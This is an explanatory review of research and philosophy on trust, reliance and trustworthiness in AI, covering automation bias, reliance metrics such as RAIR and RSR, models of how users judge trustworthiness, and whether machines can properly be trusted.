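# Trust and Trustworthiness in AI: Over-Trust, Automation Bias and People Who Follow Faulty Robots

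## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness: what the terms mean and how each is measured

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, the expectation that the system will do what a person needs when they could be harmed if it doesn't. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system would actually do what the person needs. Engineers and psychologists first studied the match between the two in autopilots, ships and factory controllers, and the same questions now arise with AI systems that advise doctors, lenders and ordinary users. People who trust a system more than it deserves may make errors they would have avoided alone, and those who trust it too little reject good advice.

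*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, builds its account of trust on the example of a driver with a navigation system. The driver is on the motorway in the morning rush hour when the device suggests a detour along local roads. She has often told friends that she trusts the device to find the fastest way, but this morning she stays on the motorway. What she tells her friends expresses an attitude, and staying on the motorway is behaviour. Whether the detour would have got her to work sooner is a fact about the device and the traffic, regardless of her opinion or choice.

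Wisniewski and colleagues vary that fact. In one situation, the driver has left in good time and the device is outdated. It goes by current traffic, and the local roads may fill up before she reaches them. In the other, an accident has blocked every lane, and an up-to-date device that forecasts traffic would take her round it. She could say and do the same things in both situations, but in the second she would be late.

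### Trust as an attitude and trust as a willingness

Two definitions dominate the literature on trust in AI, one of trust as an attitude and the other of trust as a willingness. *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together, defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters to the first, and is willing to depend on this whether or not the first can monitor or control the second.

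Both definitions require uncertainty and vulnerability. If the driver knew for certain that the detour was faster, she would not need to trust the device. If she had no appointment to keep, she would lose nothing by taking a wrong turn, and Mayer and colleagues explain that vulnerability implies having something important to lose. For a similar reason, predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news. He is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring it to him.

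The definitions differ in how close to action they place trust. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The driver believes that the device was right on most mornings last month, so she thinks well of it, intends to take its next suggestion, and takes the exit unless a lorry is in the way. Lee and See count trust as an attitude. Mayer and colleagues count it as an intention, which is still not behaviour, since they distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, call trust a belief because they want a concept that a robot can compute with.

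Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the two main definitions describe one process. A person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against how risky the situation seems without it, and is then willing or unwilling to rely on it. The driver can think highly of the device and still stay on the motorway because she got through quickly yesterday. This account seems right, and the two definitions can be reconciled by using "trust" for the attitude, as Lee and See do, and "willingness to rely" for the result of the weighing.

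### When trust and trustworthiness do not match

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude. A system is trustworthy only for a particular task under particular conditions. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, give the example of a medical decision aid, from which people may expect accurate medical advice but not accurate legal advice. They also closely examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, and found that writers often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

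Users seldom see a system's trustworthiness directly, so they estimate it from whatever they take as a sign, such as past errors, a confident tone or a brand name. These signs are called cues, and the estimate is called perceived trustworthiness. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

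Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system's trustworthiness supports. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Under-trust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's trustworthiness. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. In Lee and See's vocabulary, trust has low "resolution" if it barely differs between a poor system and an excellent one. A driver's trust has low "specificity" if she trusts her device as a whole, without distinguishing its traffic forecasts from its speed-limit display.

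Calibrated and warranted trust are worth distinguishing, although Duenser and Douglas treat the words as synonyms. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the device's trustworthiness, and warranted when that trustworthiness causes it. A driver who trusts an accurate device only because she likes the manufacturer's logo has calibrated trust, but it isn't warranted.

All these terms describe a level of trust. Advice comes one piece at a time, and a system with a good record is still wrong now and then, so researchers also need words for the single case:

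| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Automation researchers call following wrong advice an error of commission. They call it an error of omission when the aid reports nothing and the person misses the problem. The table leaves out errors of omission because they involve no advice.

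A case of over-reliance does not prove over-trust. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and its errors have no visible pattern, a person with perfectly calibrated trust will follow it every time and be wrong five times. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic errors, which an attentive person may learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always go with whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are recognisable.

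### Questionnaires, choices and error rates

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. The answers were consistent with one another (0.89 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency whose maximum is 1). In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) observe that most researchers on trust in automation wrote their own short questionnaire for a single study and chose items that simply looked suitable. Scores from different questionnaires are therefore hard to compare. Lewis and colleagues name three instruments that were developed systematically, including a twelve-item scale based on clusters of words elicited from people. Wisniewski and colleagues add that many scales mix statements about trust itself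 with statements such as "I understand what the algorithm should do", which may contribute to trust without being part of it.

Researchers measure reliance by recording what people do. The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after they see the advice. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them.

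Analyzing decisions separately for correct and incorrect advice can change the conclusion about whether a design works. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not help participants override wrong advice, which participants did in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within the range of chance.

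To measure trustworthiness, researchers run the system on cases with known answers and count its errors. The resulting error rate applies only to those cases and others like them. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, an AI adviser classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy. The experimenters then selected reviews so that the advice participants saw was right only half the time, no better than chance. An error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. A route that makes someone five minutes late for work and a route that makes them miss a flight each count as one error. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore define a system's actual trustworthiness by all possible outcomes, each with its probability and its gain or loss, and accept accuracy as an estimate.

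### Why questionnaires and choices cannot replace each other

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the choice.

In experiments, what people report about their trust or reliance can differ from how they act. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for reliance correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, a moderate link that accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Lewis and colleagues describe two older studies in which people received identical advice, believing it came from either a human or a computer.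 In one, participants had more confidence in the human but agreed with both equally. In the other, they agreed more with the computer but had less confidence in it. Lewis and colleagues also cite robot experiments in which a robot's errors changed how trustworthy people said it was but not whether they followed it.

In a study reported by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a scale meant to measure their general readiness to trust automation, then had them watch for its failures. An experimenter with only the questionnaire would have expected high scorers to miss more failures, but when the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught 53.4% and low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system, though they offer this as a guess that needs testing.

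Inferring trust from people's choices can be misleading, because people sometimes follow what they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but cooperates anyway because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Wagner and colleagues, who study robots that guide people out of emergencies, warn that an observer may infer trust from a decision someone made because they felt they had no other option. A person may also have reached the same answer before receiving the advice, in which case their agreement is not evidence of trust or reliance.

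### Two ratios, and a worked example

Experimenters can remove that last ambiguity by having people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed that appropriate reliance has two dimensions, and Schemmer and colleagues expressed each as a ratio. Both ratios exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice. It is the share of them in which the person switches:

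RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice right, person switches) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. It is the share of them in which the person stays:

RSR = (first answer right, advice wrong, person stays) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would pick the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same formulas, and Raees and Papangelis count ten experiments that use RAIR and nine that use RSR.

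Suppose a person working alone would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and an AI would get 80 right. With the AI's advice, the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees, switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 7 of the 14 where only they are right.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
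| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **100** | **81** |

RAIR is 18/24, or 0.75, and RSR is 7/14, or 0.5. The person's final score is 81, compared with 70 if they had worked alone. That is only one point more than the 80 they would have scored by always following the AI, and 13 below the 94 (56 + 14 + 24) they would have scored by always choosing correctly between the two answers.

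Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for gaining even that point. What the person saves by staying must exceed what they lose by refusing good advice:

RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

In this example, the two sides of the inequality are 0.5 × 14 = 7 and 0.25 × 24 = 6. The inequality compares the pair with the AI alone, which is enough here because the AI is stronger than the person. When the person is stronger, the pair also has to outperform the person.

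Simply counting how often someone changes their answer or agrees with the AI is a poor way to measure how well they rely on it. In the same example, the person changed their answer 25 times (18 rightly, 7 wrongly), and their final answer matched the AI's in 87 cases. A second person could produce the same two counts by switching in all 24 cases where only the AI was right and in just one of the 14 where only the AI was wrong. That person would score 93. A third could produce the same counts by switching in only 11 of the 24 and in all 14, and would score 67, worse than with no AI.

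The four-cell table is better, but it doesn't show what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. The AI was wrong 20 times and the person ended up with its answer in 13 of them, an apparent over-reliance rate of 65%. But in six of those 13 cases, the person had already chosen the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because an AI that merely shares a person's mistake has not led them away from a correct answer.

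When they applied the ratios to the hotel reviews, with 199 usable participants, they found mostly under-reliance. Among participants who saw advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR 71.87%. People who reported more trust in the questionnaire switched to right advice more often, but they also gave up their own right answers more often. This would be expected if trust makes people more likely to follow advice whatever its quality. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 for RAIR and −0.05 for RSR. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after their last review, so their experience with the advice may have affected how much trust they reported.

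A single accuracy score could hide such opposite changes in RAIR and RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, raising RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9%. They also led people to resist less bad advice than they did with no explanation, lowering RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The intervals are wide, but the direction of each effect is clear.

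To calculate the ratios, researchers need people to give a first answer before they see the advice. People who have just worked through a problem alone approach the advice differently from people who see it straight away, and may cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept the RAIR they measured low, and they call the measurement an approximation of real behaviour. Most research on appropriate reliance shares this weakness, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a decision before the advice. In everyday use, people often skip that step. A driver, for example, doesn't write down her own route before looking at the navigation screen. One possible solution, which Schemmer and colleagues mention but did not test, is to predict the first answer from data on people who worked without AI.

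### Weight of advice

Many questions call for a number, and then "switch" and "stay" are too crude. Researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the driver thinks the journey will take 40 minutes, the device shows 60, and she settles on 50. Her weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the device, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. If her first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so these cases drop out, much as cases of agreement do from the two ratios.

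Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice measures how far a person moved, but not whether moving was wise. If the journey takes an hour, the driver's compromise halved her error, but accepting the device's estimate in full would have been better. If it takes 40 minutes, her first estimate was right and the compromise made it wrong by ten minutes.

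## Why trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness a property of the system

The driver with the navigation device gives a colleague a lift. She trusts the device to find the fastest way to work. He doesn't, because it once sent him down a flooded lane. They are looking at the same screen, and the route on it either is or isn't the fastest. Their disagreement illustrates a short argument:

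1. At the same moment, two people can trust one system to different degrees for the same task.
2. The system's fitness for that task does not differ between them.
3. If trust were simply the system's fitness, people could not differ in trust where the fitness was the same.
4. So trust is not the system's fitness.

Everyday experience supports the claim that people differ in this way. One reason, according to Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, is that one person may go by their own experience with a system and another by a certificate, so they reach different estimates of the same system. The claim that fitness doesn't differ between users is more contentious, since a system may suit one person's needs better than another's. In this case, though, the driver and her colleague both want to reach the same office as soon as possible.

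The argument shows that trust and fitness are not identical, and trust doesn't require fitness either. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people may trust a model that doesn't deserve it and withhold trust from one that does. This second point needs separate support because two things can differ even when one requires the other. Knowledge, for example, requires truth. One person may know that a bridge is closed while another doesn't, but nobody can know that it is closed unless it is.

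The driver and her colleague differ in their experience and in what they expect of the device. These are facts about the two people, so trust counts as an attitude of the user. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine in the full sense, because it has no motives, but the argument requires only that users expect a system to do what they need.

### When trust or trustworthiness changes alone

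The manufacturer installs a faulty update overnight, and the device now treats a closed bridge as open. Nobody tells the driver, so the next morning she trusts the device as much as before, although it has become worse at its task. A system can also become less trustworthy without any change to its software. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises types of virus and becomes less accurate when a virus mutates.

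Trust can also change while trustworthiness stays the same. Suppose the next update gives the device a friendlier voice but doesn't change its routes, and the driver comes to trust it more. Designers can make any system seem more human, whatever its abilities, and Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which human-like features increased trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

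Users often adjust their trust eventually when a system becomes less trustworthy. The driver will think less of the device after twenty minutes in a queue at the closed bridge. But until she gets there, she trusts it as much as before even though it has become less trustworthy, so trust and trustworthiness can't be the same thing.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can program a system to be safe and reliable but cannot program trust, because trust depends on the impressions people form. One common proposal for winning trust is to make a system explain itself, but Everett and colleagues describe the evidence that this works as mixed. Of the 172 papers that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, and many of those assumed that explanations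 build trust.

### From the system's trustworthiness to the user's trust

Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model is a theory of how a system's trustworthiness leads to trust. They adapt it from psychological accounts of how people judge one another. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so an observer infers it from talkative behaviour or colourful clothes, and may be wrong. Users have to judge a system's trustworthiness in the same indirect way.

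A family doctor might use an AI system to check photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer, and need it to be right at least 90% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin. Their model starts from the system's *actual trustworthiness*, which is how well its characteristics match the user's standards for a particular task at a particular time. If nearly all of this doctor's patients have dark skin, the system falls short of her standard for accuracy.

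She cannot see this directly, so she has to estimate it from cues. To estimate it well, she needs cues that are both relevant and available. She will learn little from the maker's famous logo about how the system performs on dark skin. Accuracy figures for each skin tone would answer her question, but the maker may never have published them.

Even if the maker published them, the doctor has to notice them, and she may not if they are behind a faint link in the manual and she has a full waiting room. She then has to interpret and weigh them correctly. She might read that the system is 80% accurate on dark skin and disregard that figure because the system got her last ten cases right. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence lay people more than large-scale tests do, and that users give more weight to errors that come early in their use of a system.

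The result is *perceived trustworthiness*, which Schlicker and colleagues divide into three parts: the standards the user thinks the system meets, those she thinks it fails, and those she is unsure about. Suppose the doctor has ten standards. She believes the system meets six and fails one, and she can't tell about the other three. Whether she trusts it depends on her personal threshold. If six are enough, she becomes willing to rely on the system despite the failing and her doubts. This count is a simplification, because Schlicker and colleagues expect cues to combine in more complicated ways, and a single cue may change her overall assessment.

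This step can also fail. A doctor who trusts easily might trust a system that meets only three out of ten requirements, even if her estimate of it is accurate.

Users have a separate threshold for acting on the system's output, which rises with the risk. The doctor may trust the system but still want nine requirements met before she sends someone home without a second opinion. People also follow advice from sources they say they trust less. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

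Much of the doctor's evidence will come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call this kind of evidence secondary cues. Suppose the developer tells a certifier how accurate the system is overall, but not what share of melanomas it catches. The certifier awards a label, a manager who cares mainly about cost buys the system because of the label, and the doctor sees that her colleagues seem happy with it. Each of them has judged the system by their own standards. The doctor can badly misjudge the system even if no one has lied to her. People do sometimes lie, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues mention.

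The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues say that researchers still have to test each of its parts. Testing will be difficult because users may not be able to name the standards they applied or the cues they used. For now, the model's main use is to diagnose why a user has misjudged a system. For example, publishing accuracy by skin tone would help a doctor who couldn't get the figures, but not one who had read and ignored them.

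### How trust can be mistaken

Trust is subjective in the sense that it belongs to a person, but unlike a preference for tea over coffee, it can be mistaken. Someone who trusts a system expects it to do something, and the system may not do it.

People can also trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes eight cases, according to whether the person trusts or distrusts the system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason is good. Only two are satisfactory: trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, each for a good reason.

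A patient who trusts a reliable medical AI merely because it is convenient gets sound advice, but would trust a dangerous system just as readily if it were convenient too. Another patient checks one recommendation from an unreliable system, finds that it agrees with the medical guidelines, and concludes that the rest of its advice must be good. This patient had a better reason for trusting the system but generalised too far from it.

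Distrust can be misplaced too. A patient may reject a sound system out of prejudice against the head of the company that makes it. By contrast, a patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system if its developers trained it only on data from other populations.

An inaccurate estimate isn't always the user's fault. If nobody has published the system's accuracy on dark skin, the doctor may use every available cue sensibly and still overestimate the system. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate. They recommend making the missing cues available before accusing users of poorly calibrated trust.

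### Warranted trust and how to test for it

Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust takes account of the reasons for that trust. It starts with a "contract", a stated or unstated commitment about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted, in the causal sense introduced earlier, if changing the system's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change her trust.

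Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted, like that of the driver who liked the logo on her device.

The contract has to be explicit because a system may be trustworthy in some cases and not in others, and a general claim that it is trustworthy can hide this. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who learns this has good reason to trust the model's predictions for salaried applicants.

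Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how the system reasons and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports a claim with respectable studies. Users who don't know what good reasoning on the task looks like can't gain this kind of trust, however simple the system is. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's results, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires a sound way of evaluating those results, since a good score on unrepresentative cases doesn't reliably predict performance on future ones.

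To find out whether trust is warranted, an experimenter can't simply ask users how much they trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, by improving its predictions or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much a user's trust changes when a system's performance changes indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Suppose two drivers each rate their trust in a navigation device at 6 out of 7. An experimenter then degrades the device so that it finds the fastest route on 60% of mornings instead of 90%. After a month, one driver's rating has dropped to 3 and the other's is still 6. Only the driver whose rating fell has shown that her trust depended on the device's performance.

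For the test to work, users need time to discover the change. If their trust is measured the morning after the silent update, it will look unwarranted no matter what it is based on. The experimenter also has to keep everything else the same. If a degraded system also responds more slowly, users may trust it less because of the delay. Jacovi and colleagues' definition requires only that trust change, so it would count trust as warranted even if trust fell whenever the system improved. The test should instead require trust to rise and fall with trustworthiness.

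Trust also requires that users have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven datasets that researchers often use to study explanations of language models and judged that only two or three involved both enough effort and enough risk for trust to be a meaningful question.

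Jacovi and colleagues describe research on unwarranted trust as underdeveloped, but they cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics behind the models, were susceptible to it. Besides asking for ratings, an experimenter could study how closely people watch a system. Ferrario and Loi (2022) link trust to a reduced need for monitoring and present this as compatible with accounts of warranted contractual trust. If users check a system no more often after it degrades, their trust may be unwarranted, but they may also be too busy to check.

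### Whether trustworthiness depends on the user

Schlicker and colleagues reject the separation argument's assumption that a system's fitness for a task is the same for everyone. They regard a system's characteristics as objective but its actual trustworthiness as always relative to the person using it. In one of their examples, a novice and an expert each want a diagnostic system that does better than they would alone, so an accuracy of 85% may be enough for the novice while the expert needs 95%. A system can also serve two people with the same standards differently, for example by detecting melanoma better on one person's skin than on the other's.

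This is a good reason to call trustworthiness relational, but not to call it an attitude. Whether a shoe fits depends on the wearer's foot, but not on what the wearer thinks of the shoe. Similarly, the melanoma system is 80% accurate on dark skin even if a dark-skinned patient feels sure that it works well for him. The argument also holds when the standard and the conditions are fixed along with the task. Two equally skilled experts who examine the same patients and both require 95% accuracy can still trust the system to different degrees.

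A more difficult problem is that the standards are themselves in the user's mind. Schlicker and colleagues accept that a user who lowers her standards increases the system's actual trustworthiness. If the expert lowers her standard from 95% to 85%, a system with 90% accuracy becomes trustworthy for her, although the system hasn't changed. But she has changed the question from whether the system reaches 95% to whether it reaches 85%. The answer to the first question was always "no" and the answer to the second always "yes", however much she trusted the system.

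Anyone who claims that a system is trustworthy therefore needs to state the task, the conditions and the standard. Similarly, Schlicker and colleagues recommend that "trustworthy AI" labels come with a summary of the standards the certifier applied. Otherwise, buyers may assume that the certifier's standards match their own.

### A formula that includes what observers think

Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, go further and include observers' perceptions in trustworthiness itself. They start from a standard definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and reinterpret it as an attribute that observers assign to a system when it meets their expectations. Their formula for overall trustworthiness is:

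T = 1 ÷ (1 + |Ti − Tp|)

Ti is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system actually has. Tp is perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how closely the behaviour observers see matches what they expect. For example, if a robot moves awkwardly while pouring water, an observer may doubt that it can do the job, which lowers Tp even if the robot has every quality it needs.

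Some values show what the formula measures:

| Intrinsic trustworthiness (Ti) | Perceived trustworthiness (Tp) | Overall trustworthiness (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A robot that has none of the qualities it needs gets the highest possible score if everyone recognises that it is useless, while a perfect robot that nobody believes in gets 0.5. Stranger still, the last two rows show that an engineer could raise the score from 0.71 to 1 by removing some of the robot's useful qualities until it was as poor as people thought.

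The formula measures how well perception matches reality, which is closer to what Schlicker and colleagues call the accuracy of an assessment. It also depends on the distinction it is supposed to overcome, because calculating the gap between Ti and Tp requires treating them as separate quantities.

Bisconti and colleagues separate intrinsic from perceived trustworthiness for clarity, but acknowledge that a sharp line between them is contentious. Developers choose which qualities to build in, so even the intrinsic ones reflect somebody's view of what matters. But whether a bridge holds doesn't depend on its engineers' opinion of it, even though they chose how thick to make the supports. Bisconti and colleagues also note that their formula ignores changes over time and covers only one system and one observer, and they have yet to test it in experiments.

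### When trust affects how well person and system perform together

A system's usefulness often depends on how much its users trust it. In the earlier worked example, three people received advice from an AI that was right 80 times in 100, and they scored 81, 93 and 67. One could argue that the AI was more trustworthy when used by the person who scored 93, and therefore that how a user relies on a system is part of its trustworthiness.

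But all three received equally good advice and differed in how well they used it. Their scores measure how well the person and the AI performed together, and the AI's trustworthiness is only one cause of that performance. From the scores alone, nobody could tell whether the person who scored 67 had a poor adviser or used a good one poorly.

The objection is harder to answer when a system needs its user's attention to work safely. A car that steers itself may still need a driver to take over now and then. If she trusts it so much that she stops watching the road, the journey becomes more dangerous. A claim about the car's trustworthiness therefore has to include the driver's attention as a condition, because the car is trustworthy with an attentive driver and untrustworthy without one. Both facts hold whatever she thinks of the car, but her trust helps determine whether she pays attention,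 and so which fact matters on a given day.

Trust can change the system. In the model of Schlicker and colleagues, a user who loses confidence in a system may send its designers a bug report, and the designers may then improve it. Lower trust can therefore make a system more trustworthy, which would be impossible if trust and trustworthiness were the same thing.

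## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They agree that people depend on machines, often with good reason, but they reserve the word "trust" for dependence on someone who could betray us. If they are right, a driver who relies on her navigation device does not trust it, even if she says she does.

### Disappointment and betrayal

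In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting people, as opposed to merely relying on them, means relying on their good will. Suppose someone has poisoned food at a local shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and though they no longer trust other people, they may rely on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners. They can also both rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and trust him not to want them harmed.

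Trust differs from mere reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who repeats a secret, however, does betray the person who told her. Kant's neighbours only relied on him even though he was a person, so the difference between trust and reliance isn't simply the difference between people and things.

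Good will alone doesn't make someone trustworthy. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The parents left her some discretion but expected her to recognize its limits.

A passenger can trust a pilot without knowing whether the pilot cares about her. Cases like this support the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that motives and good will don't distinguish trust from reliance. For her, trust requires a commitment by the person trusted. If someone reliably brings too much lunch to work, a colleague may come to count on the leftovers. But nobody promised him any, so he has no grounds to feel betrayed when there are none. On Hawley's account, trustworthy people keep the commitments they make and avoid those they can't keep, whatever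 their motives.

### Ryan's argument against "trustworthy AI"

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this tradition to attack the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group had adopted. He lists five components of trust. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and has a view about why it will act. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. The argument concerns the other two:

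1. To trust someone is to expect them to act out of good will, or to act as they ought to and answer for it if they don't.
2. An AI system cannot act out of good will, because it feels nothing and nothing matters to it.
3. An AI system cannot answer for what it does. The people who make and use it must.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it.
5. Only something that people can properly trust can be trustworthy. So an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy.

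Ryan uses "reliability" to mean something close to what engineers and psychologists call trustworthiness, so he isn't denying that some systems deserve more confidence than others.

Premise 1 conflicts with the "rational" account, on which trusting someone just means predicting from the evidence that they will do what you want. AI systems can easily be trusted in this sense. Ryan answers with a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. If trust were just prediction, the women could trust him, but Ryan thinks they can only rely on him. Ryan adds that trust can also go beyond the evidence, as when people make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before.

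The employer case is convincing about people but less so about machines. The women have reason not to trust him because he has a bad motive, which fear keeps in check, but a thermostat has no bad motive. The case shows that ill will rules out trust, while premise 1 also depends on the claim that having no will at all rules it out.

For premise 2, Ryan draws on Herman Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light, even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative.

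Premise 3 conflicts with a well-known 2004 argument by Andreas Matthias that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies are already held responsible for products that behave in ways they didn't intend. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash because the car had made its own decision.

Ryan also argues on practical grounds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people behind it. Durán and Pozzi (2025) report similar fears in their survey of the philosophical debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Joanna Bryson expects malicious companies to escape liability by blaming a system's autonomy, and DeCamp and Tilburt worry that talk of trusting AI will devalue doctors. Ryan proposes replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping the phrase.

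These are predictions about the effects of using the word "trust", and Ryan offers no measurements to support them. They are also independent of the five steps, because someone could accept that machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust and still consider the word a harmless figure of speech, as when people say they trust an old car.

### Obligations that come from a function

One reply to Ryan is that trustworthiness does require more than reliability, but that the extra ingredient need not be psychological. On this view, something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and artefacts have obligations because they have functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, which is part of why hearts still exist. Similarly,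 people still make knives because earlier knives cut things. When the two kinds conflict, the historical function takes priority.

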